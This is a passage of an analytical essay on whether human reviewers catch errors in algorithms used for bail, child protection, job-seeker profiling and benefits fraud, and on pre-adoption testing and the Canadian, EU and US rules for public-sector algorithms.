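Measuring accuracy is harder, because when a judge demands cash bail nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. This selective labels problem affects most attempts to work out *e*, *d* and *f* from official records. Random assignment allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the PSA, though not either rate itself. They found no significant difference. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by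 recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the recommendations might be too severe.

On these estimates, the judge's overrides did more good than harm. The county would have been wrong to replace the judge with the PSA, but giving the judge the PSA did not improve accuracy. An agency that checked only whether its reviewers improved on the algorithm would count this arrangement as a success.

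Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question how far the result applies elsewhere. The trial involved one judge, who saw the PSA in about half of all cases. That judge may have ignored it to treat every defendant consistently, and might rely on it more if it were always available. Raji and Liu also suggest that judges respond less to a tool when it flags more people than they can deal with, or when they have seen it make mistakes. A trial therefore tests one way of using an algorithm, and the effect may change when a court uses it in every case.

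A more accurate algorithm might also change the comparison. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated the results if courts had followed it. They estimated that courts could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants charged with minor offences.

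Such averages hide large differences between judges. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges whose cases had been assigned at random, and found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. To find out why, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, Angelova's team went back to the case reports, added facts that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, and trained a model to predict each group's decisions. Both groups of judges had this information, but it helped to predict only the better judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult when there were aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave.

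Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. This counts against the common view that reviewers approve whatever the computer recommends. But judges have more status and independence than most officials who work with algorithms, and almost all of these studies are American.

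### Child protection

The best evidence that ordinary officials can catch an algorithm's errors comes from Allegheny County. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the family's records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A call worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

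After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been corrupting the scores. When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries returned zero even though records existed. Workers who did not know about the fault had therefore made real decisions after seeing scores that were sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

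Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. According to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers used their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation despite a low score. The researchers did not find that the tool had significantly increased or reduced racial or economic disparities.

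This study deserves more weight than most of the laboratory evidence because it involves trained staff, real families and errors that nobody had planned. Green acknowledges it as an exception to his general finding. Its evidence is limited, though, because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and "correct" here means what the tool would have displayed with complete records, not what later happened to the child. The study also provides more evidence about *d* than about *f*. Workers treated wrong scores differently from right ones, as good review requires, but the comparison does not measure how many sound recommendations they wrongly overrode.

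*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a later trial that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and measured what happened to them. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult a score that estimated each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They did not have to use the score, but did so in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

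Children in families for whom the score was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by a statistically significant amount. The improvement was largest for the children who would otherwise have suffered most.

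The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, which means that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

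Grimon and Mills attribute the improvement to a division of labour. The score summarised a family's history, which workers otherwise had to piece together from several databases. It did not account for the new allegation, which only the team had heard. Teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family in their notes. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

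The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, that approach did no better than the teams with the score. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. These estimates depend on modelling, unlike the comparison between teams with and without the score. Still, the trial provides the strongest evidence so far that officials and an algorithm can do better together than either would alone. It appeared after Green reached his pessimistic conclusion.

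### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but workers in both child-protection studies had relevant information that the score did not contain. Call workers in Allegheny County had heard the caller, and the Colorado teams had read the allegation. Participants in laboratory studies typically had only a few facts, which the algorithm had already used. This contrast gives some empirical support to the Dutch guidance that reviewers must consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. But the weaker judges in Angelova's study show that extra information can also mislead, so an agency needs evidence that its staff use it well.

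Less evidence supports another common legal requirement, that reviewers understand how the algorithm works. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Making a model more transparent can even make people worse at noticing its errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to a recommendation. Colorado's social workers knew what the score was based on but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. Knowing what the score was based on may have been enough for them to recognize what it left out.

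Reviewers also need to notice an error when they make the decision. In Allegheny County, a score based on missing records could conflict with the records a worker could see. A judge has no such clue when reading a forecast of reoffending, because even a correct estimate of the risk doesn't determine whether the person will reoffend. Some errors are also easier to notice than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland who received recommended sentences that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

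Discrimination is especially hard to notice from a single file. If an algorithm rates one immigrant's claim as high risk, the rating may be reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many claims, which a caseworker reviewing one case at a time cannot do.

Feedback could help officials learn when to override an algorithm, but it has to be about whether their own predictions were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laypeople predicted reoffending relatively well in one experiment where they learned after each case whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, telling participants about the algorithm's accuracy had little effect on their decisions.

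In real offices, feedback is usually slow and one-sided. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but can never learn that a detained defendant would not have committed one. Officials who see only one kind of mistake may become too cautious, or stop trusting an algorithm that is right more often than they are. In the hypothetical benefits case, an appeals officer restored the claimant's benefits after eleven weeks. Unless the agency told the caseworker who had suspended them that his decision had been reversed, he would treat the next claim like hers the same way.

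## How organisations weaken review and misplace the blame

An official can think that an algorithm is poor and still let its results stand. Poland's job centres did this on a large scale. From 2014 to 2019 they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. In an official evaluation, 80 per cent of the centres said that the system should change and 44 per cent said that it was useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet counsellors changed the software's choice of profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a ministry figure that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The counsellors' working conditions explain more of this low rate than misplaced trust in the software, which is an unlikely cause.

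### Poland's profiles for job seekers

The software proposed a profile from 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. A counsellor collected the other sixteen in an interview and entered them as standard answers. The software gave points for the answers, combined them into scores for "distance from the labour market" and readiness to work, and compared these with fixed cut-off points. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Roughly a third of job seekers got profile III, which shut them out of most programmes. The counsellor could accept the proposed profile or change it, and about half of all counsellors had changed at least one.

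They had little time to consider doing so. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions, and in 2015 most took no more than four minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all. Changing a profile also required a written justification, which would have lengthened the average interview by more than a third if it took two minutes.

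Targets made matters worse for the people the software had rated lowest. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager described telling employees to "pick raisins", meaning to give training to the people most likely to complete it and find work. Counsellors met some people in profile II every week, but some in profile III only twice a year. Someone the software had wrongly put in profile III might therefore seldom see the counsellor who could correct the mistake.

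Job seekers could do little to help counsellors find errors. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire because it feared people would give false answers to get more help. Job seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and some did not know they had been profiled. They had no right to appeal against the profile. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled in 2016 that they were public information.

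A counsellor who changed a profile also took a personal risk. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, but accepting the proposed profile required no explanation. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS describes the same fear as a general problem, particularly when the system's recommendation later proves correct.

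Some simple arithmetic shows how strongly such a fear can discourage overrides. Suppose that an official thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects an amount of blame *b*. If she overrides it and it was right, she expects a larger amount, *B*. To keep her expected blame low, she will override only if

p > B / (b + B)

If *B* is nine times *b*, she must be more than 90 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it. An agency that considered both mistakes equally serious would want her to override it whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure.

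Fear of blame can also lead people to override an algorithm. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants. A judge may expect more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would not have committed one.

Managers can reduce or increase these pressures. Every Polish job centre had the same software, but staff in many areas treated its result as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference partly to local organisational culture. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, identifies four kinds of influence on review: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time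 pressure, productivity targets and hierarchy make it rational for staff to rely on the machine. He also reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors.

### What the override rate leaves out

Polish counsellors influenced more results than the 0.58 per cent counted. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a looser figure of below 4 per cent for the system, but neither number includes what counsellors did before the software calculated a profile. The 22 standard answers about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person was put in profile III regardless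 of the score.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such practices as working around the system without openly correcting it. The ministry had discouraged open overrides, so some discretion probably moved into the interview, where nobody recorded it or asked for reasons. A low override rate can therefore conceal much human influence, both helpful and harmful. An inspector who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that the software made nearly all the decisions.

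The system would have had a basic defect even if counsellors had had more time and sympathetic managers. Polish law required profiles to match people's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in the ministry's internal documents that it had adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of job seekers in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, which it expected to move hundreds of thousands of people between profiles. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) also found that the data were unreliable and that the ministry had fitted the formula to its prior assumptions. Counsellors could correct an individual's profile, but they could not change these proportions or the budget behind them.

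Outsiders did more than reviewers to end the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won the court case that made the scoring rules public. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. By the time profiling ended in June 2019, it had become a routine exercise, according to Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*.

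### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Employees of the Dutch tax authority had less information than the Polish counsellors, who knew what a job seeker had told them. The Dutch employees checked childcare benefit claims selected by a risk model that the authority used from 2013. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why an application had scored highly.

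Reviewers need to know why a family's score is high so that they know what to check. An employee who knew that a sudden rise in childcare hours had raised the score could ask for the invoices and settle the question. If she knows only that the family is "high risk", she has to search the whole file for something wrong. Childcare claims involve changing hours, incomes and providers, so a long search will often turn up some discrepancy, which makes the score seem right. An employee who does not know that nationality raised the score cannot allow for that either.

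A small discrepancy could be ruinous, because the authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who could not document a minor part of their costs. A reviewer with better information might have cleared more families, but she could not have changed that practice alone. The risk score also explains only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to its clients as a group.

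### A false sense of security

Green's second objection to human oversight policies is that they make weak algorithms look safe. When legislators and the public worry about an algorithm's errors, the agency reassures them by saying that a human will check each result, without fixing the algorithm. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its AMAS algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limitations.

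*State v. Loomis* is his main legal example. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the trial judge had seen his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court shared some of Loomis's doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it let courts keep using COMPAS as long as judges also received a list of the concerns raised about it. The court also worried that sentencing people by a score would violate due process, so it held that a score may inform certain aspects of a sentence but not determine them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

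Green argues that this reasoning is self-defeating, because a score has no purpose if judges may use it only when they would have reached the same result anyway, and scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This argument overlooks that a score could be one of several considerations and change the result only in close cases. The court could also find that the score had not affected Loomis's sentence without requiring that scores never affect any sentence.

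His criticism of the warnings is stronger. A judge who reads that COMPAS may be biased still cannot tell whether the score in front of her is too high. A similar warning made no difference to the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The Wisconsin court assumed that judges would know how to use the warnings, but cited no evidence that they could.

Later evidence gives some support to the court's faith in judges. In a trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, the judge's departures from the recommendation appear to have done more good than harm. The trial covered one judge, a different score and decisions about bail, so it cannot justify the use of COMPAS in sentencing. But it does show that a court may sometimes be right to rely on judicial discretion, and that researchers can test whether it is.

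Green concludes that policymakers should improve or stop using an algorithm if they would not trust it without frequent overrides, or if it ignores something essential to the decision. The Colorado child-protection trial counts against the second condition, because the score helped there even though it left out the new allegation. An incomplete algorithm can be useful if officials reliably have the missing information.

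It is also hard to establish how much the promise of human review affects adoption. *Loomis* is good evidence of an effect because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the score. In Austria and Poland, governments cited the human role when describing or defending their systems, but they might have gone ahead without it.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer also gives leaders and vendors someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

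One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed in the control room, where a light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what the control panel showed.

Green describes a similar pattern after the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit. All three companies behind the facial recognition system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The following year the police chief told *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

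The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If so, investigators had to reject 96 of every 100 matches, and their work was almost the only protection against a wrongful arrest. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors responsible for introducing a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. He accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. Both the officers and their leaders can have failed, and it is unjust to punish only one group. In this case, discipline extended beyond the lowest rank to a commanding officer.

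Green concludes that only a ban on police use of facial recognition could remedy these harms. Requiring officers to have independent evidence before an arrest would be a narrower remedy for this particular mistake, but it would not answer his objection to the surveillance itself.

The law can reward an organisation for having a nominal reviewer even when nobody intends to find a scapegoat. Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations a reason to claim that a human was involved. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

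In the Dutch scandal, by contrast, the blame did not fall mainly on front-line staff. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters, so the people it had harmed bore the blame. Then in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Leaders can therefore be held to account even when employees have checked the files, although here it took a national scandal.

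### Why keep a named decision-maker

Removing the reviewer would not necessarily make leaders more accountable. Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and Australia used its Robodebt scheme to raise welfare debts, without an official judging each case. The people affected had nobody who could explain the decision or reconsider it on the spot. A named official can hear a person's side, give reasons and answer a court's questions about what she considered. She may also be the first to notice that a system is failing, as many Polish job centres did.

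This is a good argument for having a decision-maker, but it does not justify blaming her for everything. An official can fairly answer for what she could see and change. Her managers should answer for her caseload and how they treat overrides, and the agency's leaders should answer for the choice of system and the reasons provided with its scores. In the hypothetical benefits case, the caseworker could have opened the payslips, but he did not choose his caseload or withhold the reason for the score. If the agency disciplined only him, the next caseworker would make the same mistake.

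Supporters of human review can also reply that bad conditions are a reason to improve review. Some Polish job centres used the same software better than others, which supports this argument. So do the child-protection studies in Allegheny County and Colorado, where staff used a score well in their ordinary work. Green's pessimism rests largely on experiments about how people judge algorithms, which seldom reproduce a good working environment.

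But no reviewer could have removed the quotas from Poland's formula or ended the Dutch practice of demanding full repayment. Polish counsellors and Dutch tax officials needed better conditions, and their agencies also needed someone with the power to change or stop the whole system.

Proper review is expensive too. The hypothetical benefits agency flags 200 claims a week. Spending fifteen minutes on each takes 50 hours of staff time. Spending an hour on each would take 200 hours, so the agency would have to hire more caseworkers or flag fewer claims. An estimate of an algorithm's savings will therefore be too high if it assumes hurried reviews.

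## Justifying and testing an algorithm before it is adopted

An agency can estimate the cost of proper review before it buys any software. Institutional oversight, Green's alternative to relying on human reviewers, would require it to go further and publish a written case for any algorithm it wanted to use in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that officials can oversee it. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. Without such evidence, the assumption would be that human oversight does not work. Green also expects this process to make leaders answer for their choice of algorithm, because they will find it harder to blame front-line staff for a system they had to justify themselves.

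### Whether to use an algorithm at all

The agency first checks whether its proposed use of an algorithm should be off limits, however good the software is. Green calls such limits "red lines". Critics of facial recognition and predictive policing, for example, think these tools violate basic rights, so greater accuracy or better human review would not satisfy them. Many American jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of one or both.

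People disagree about which uses of AI should be prohibited. Before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked for limits on five kinds of AI, including risk assessment in criminal justice and systems for border control. The proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of those the organisations had listed, classing them as high-risk.

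If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs. Software follows rules set in advance, so it should have a smaller role when an official must weigh conflicting aims in a case that nobody could have classified beforehand. Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction problems but not decisions that balance a prediction against other factors. For example, predicting the chance that a defendant will miss a court date doesn't settle whether that chance justifies jailing someone who cares for a child.

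The agency also has to establish how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how good its advice is rather than how much staff believe it. Someone must have tested it for the task in question and found it accurate and fair. The agency must be able to measure properly the outcome that the algorithm predicts, and the source code, training data and development must be open to inspection. Green sets a higher standard for decisions where mistakes do more damage. The hypothetical benefits model would probably fail because its designers trained it on claims that investigators had chosen to check, and those records cannot show how common fraud is in the claims they did not check.

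Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a table.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited human supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

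The table contains no examples, but evidence suggests where some real systems belong in it. Avola, the Dutch program that encodes the legal conditions for welfare benefits, could decide mostly alone if tests confirmed that it applied the law correctly, but only on conditions that leave no room for judgement, such as an income limit. Poland's profiling of job seekers belongs in the category where people should decide alone, because matching a person to a job programme takes judgement and the formula relied on poor data and fixed quotas.

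Dane County's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is harder to classify. Bail decisions require a lot of discretion, and researchers estimated that following the PSA alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. Even if the county considered the PSA trustworthy, Green would allow it only with evidence that it improved the judge's decisions. The trial found no significant improvement, so by Green's standard the judge should decide without it.

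The table is too strict in that it excludes less trustworthy algorithms from decisions that need much discretion without first requiring a trial. The Colorado child-protection score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, which is a questionable measure of harm because it depends partly on what officials decide. A cautious agency could have rejected the score for that reason, but children did better when social workers had it. Green describes the cells as the ends of two scales rather than sharp categories, so an agency could reasonably let good trial evidence outweigh its initial classification of an algorithm.

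### Testing officials and the algorithm together

A trustworthy algorithm can still lead to bad decisions when officials use it, and testing the software alone can mislead an agency about fairness as well as accuracy. The legal scholar Talia Gillis gives an example in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. She and two colleagues showed with a formal model that excluding a characteristic such as ethnicity from an algorithm may fail to reduce disparities, and can increase them, if the person who reads its output is biased. A caseworker who wrongly believes that immigrants cheat more often might add his own suspicion to a score that ignores immigration status, whereas a score that included it might have corrected his belief.

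Green therefore wants agencies and developers to test people and algorithms together before adoption. They would start with laypeople in a laboratory or on an online platform, because these experiments are quick and cheap, put nobody at risk and can include many participants. The experiments would be used to identify problems in how people and algorithms work together and to try remedies, such as asking users for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Practitioners would then test the most promising versions, also in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could oversee it as planned.

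The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how officials use the algorithm, since this may change over time, as it did with Kentucky's judges. It would record overrides and check them for racial disparities. Green adds that the agency should check whether staff lose their sense of responsibility for decisions.

Laypeople usually have little more information than the algorithm uses, so an agency that tests a tool on them might reject one that its better-informed staff would have used well. Laboratory tests can also be too optimistic. If the hypothetical benefits agency gave caseworkers an hour per claim and put the payslips in front of them, they would probably catch the late wage report. That result would be weak evidence of how a caseworker would perform with thirty files to clear and the payslips in another database.

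The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the office that will use the algorithm, with its normal caseloads, records and rules about overrides. The agency should randomly assign which officials or cases get the algorithm, decide in advance how large an improvement would justify adoption, and measure what happens to the people affected. Agreement between staff and the algorithm does not show that a decision is correct, because both may be wrong. In a benefits office, experienced reviewers who had not seen the scores could fully investigate a random sample of claims, including claims the algorithm had not flagged, and compare their findings with the original decisions. The Colorado trial met the most important of these conditions, because it assigned the score at random and used hospital records to measure harm.

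Green's sequence does not include such a trial before adoption. A trial affects real people, so it is already a limited use of the algorithm. An agency could therefore seek public approval twice, first for a trial with a fixed end date and then for general use.

### Why repeated exposure complicates trials

An official in a trial of an algorithm changes as the trial goes on, whereas a doctor in a drug trial only prescribes the drug. The official may come to rely on the algorithm's advice, grow tired of its warnings, or learn when it tends to be wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

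Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. Suppose a benefits office has run a six-month trial and now compares the error rates of four groups of caseworkers. The figures are invented.

| Caseworkers' experience | Errors per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| Never had the algorithm | 20 |
| See it for the first time this month | 15 |
| Have used it for six months | 18 |
| Used it until this month, then lost it | 24 |

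First-time users make 5 fewer errors than caseworkers who never had the algorithm (the *immediate effect*). Experienced users make 3 more errors than first-time users (the *habituation effect*). The sum of these is the *global effect* of 2 fewer errors, which the agency can expect if everybody uses the algorithm all the time. Caseworkers who have just lost the algorithm make 4 more errors than those who never had it (the *skilling effect*), so they have become worse at deciding on their own and the office would have trouble if the software failed.

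A short trial would mostly measure the immediate effect, so this office would expect a benefit more than twice as large as the one that lasts. Smaller effects also take larger trials to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), a trial needs about 900 claims in each group to detect a fall from 20 to 15 errors per 100, and about 6,000 in each group to detect a fall from 20 to 18. An office that reviews 200 claims a week could finish the first trial in nine weeks, but the second would take more than a year. Both would take longer if decisions by the same caseworker were similar, as they usually are.

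Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly assigning officials to have the algorithm throughout the trial, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. This design gives less precise estimates than a simple comparison between officials who always have the algorithm and officials who never do. The simple comparison is therefore adequate if an agency wants to know only the global effect and can wait long enough for habits to form.

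A third common method, deciding case by case whether an official sees the algorithm's advice, gives biased results when officials change their behaviour over time. Researchers in Dane County used this method and tested whether seeing the PSA in some cases affected the judge's later decisions. They found no sign of it but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. Raji and Liu point to a remedy from economics, in which researchers vary the share of people who receive an intervention as well as who receives it. In courts, some judges would see a score in a quarter of their cases and others in nearly all of them. Comparing the two groups would show whether judges respond differently when a score is almost always available.

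Wang and Baiocchi note that a trial may find no benefit from an algorithm because its advice, though good, is presented unhelpfully. Under Green's approach, the agency could change the presentation and test again, but it would have to keep the algorithm out of ordinary use until then.

### Public review and approval

Once the agency has its evidence, Green wants someone outside the agency to decide whether it can adopt the algorithm. His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A department must publish reports on the proposed uses, their impacts and how it will govern them. The council discusses the reports at an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal.

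For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like notice-and-comment, which American federal agencies usually use to make regulations. An agency announces its proposal, accepts comments from anyone, and explains how its final rule takes them into account. Courts often check whether the agency responded properly to the comments.

These two processes give the public different amounts of power. Cambridge's elected councillors can refuse approval, but a federal agency usually makes the final decision itself after considering the comments. Notice-and-comment therefore provides review without the independent approval that Green's proposal calls for. A vote has limits too, since a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a small or unpopular group. This is one reason to settle the red lines and examine the evidence before the vote.

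### What Canada, the EU and the United States require

In 2022 Green found that some policies required agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness before use, but none required them to test people and algorithms together beforehand. Three of the most developed procedures have changed or appeared since then.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal institutions. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules-based systems. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American AI guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

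Departments must complete a scored questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they launch it, and they must publish the final version. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Sixty-five questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards carry up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, which is 60, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels:

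- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25 per cent
- Level II (moderate impact): 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III (high impact): 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV (very high impact): 76 per cent or more

A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is level III. If the department earns 60 points for safeguards, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to level II. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but at level II the software may decide without direct human involvement.

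The scoring has two weaknesses. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 points for safeguards, so a department can earn the deduction without any points for consultation. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in addition to the questionnaire, departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch, and from level II upwards they must also publish a peer review. The 2023 version requires at least one qualified expert for the review at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV. It also requires approval from the department's deputy head at level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at level IV. Level IV approval therefore involves elected politicians but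 not a public debate.

These tests cover the data and the software, and departments can complete them without involving the officials who will use the system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, proposed that departments record human overrides and correct any problems they reveal. These records would be useful for monitoring, but departments would start keeping them only once the system was affecting people.

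Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most types of high-risk system. The body must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify a national supervisory authority of the results but does not need permission to use the system.

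Public bodies do not have to do this until December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it along with the Act's other duties on such systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), advised businesses to treat the changes mainly as extra time and not as a material relaxation of their duties.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Examples include AI that helps determine eligibility for federal benefits or detect fraud. Agencies had 365 days to adopt the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

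An agency must follow seven practices. Before using the AI, it must test it and complete an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and estimate costs and savings. An employee who took no part in the development reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

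The exceptions are wide. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. Limited pilots certified by the chief AI officer must follow the practices only where practicable. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, so a program like Avola would not count. An agency might also argue that a score is not a "principal basis" for a decision because its officials consider other things.

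| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | United States, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | Federal institutions | Public bodies and some private ones | Federal agencies, except in intelligence |
| **Comparison with the existing process** | Reasons for automating and expected performance | Not required | Required |
| **Review before use** | Peer review from level II | None; the authority receives the results | An employee outside the development team |
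| **Joint test of officials and algorithm** | Not required | Not required | Not required |

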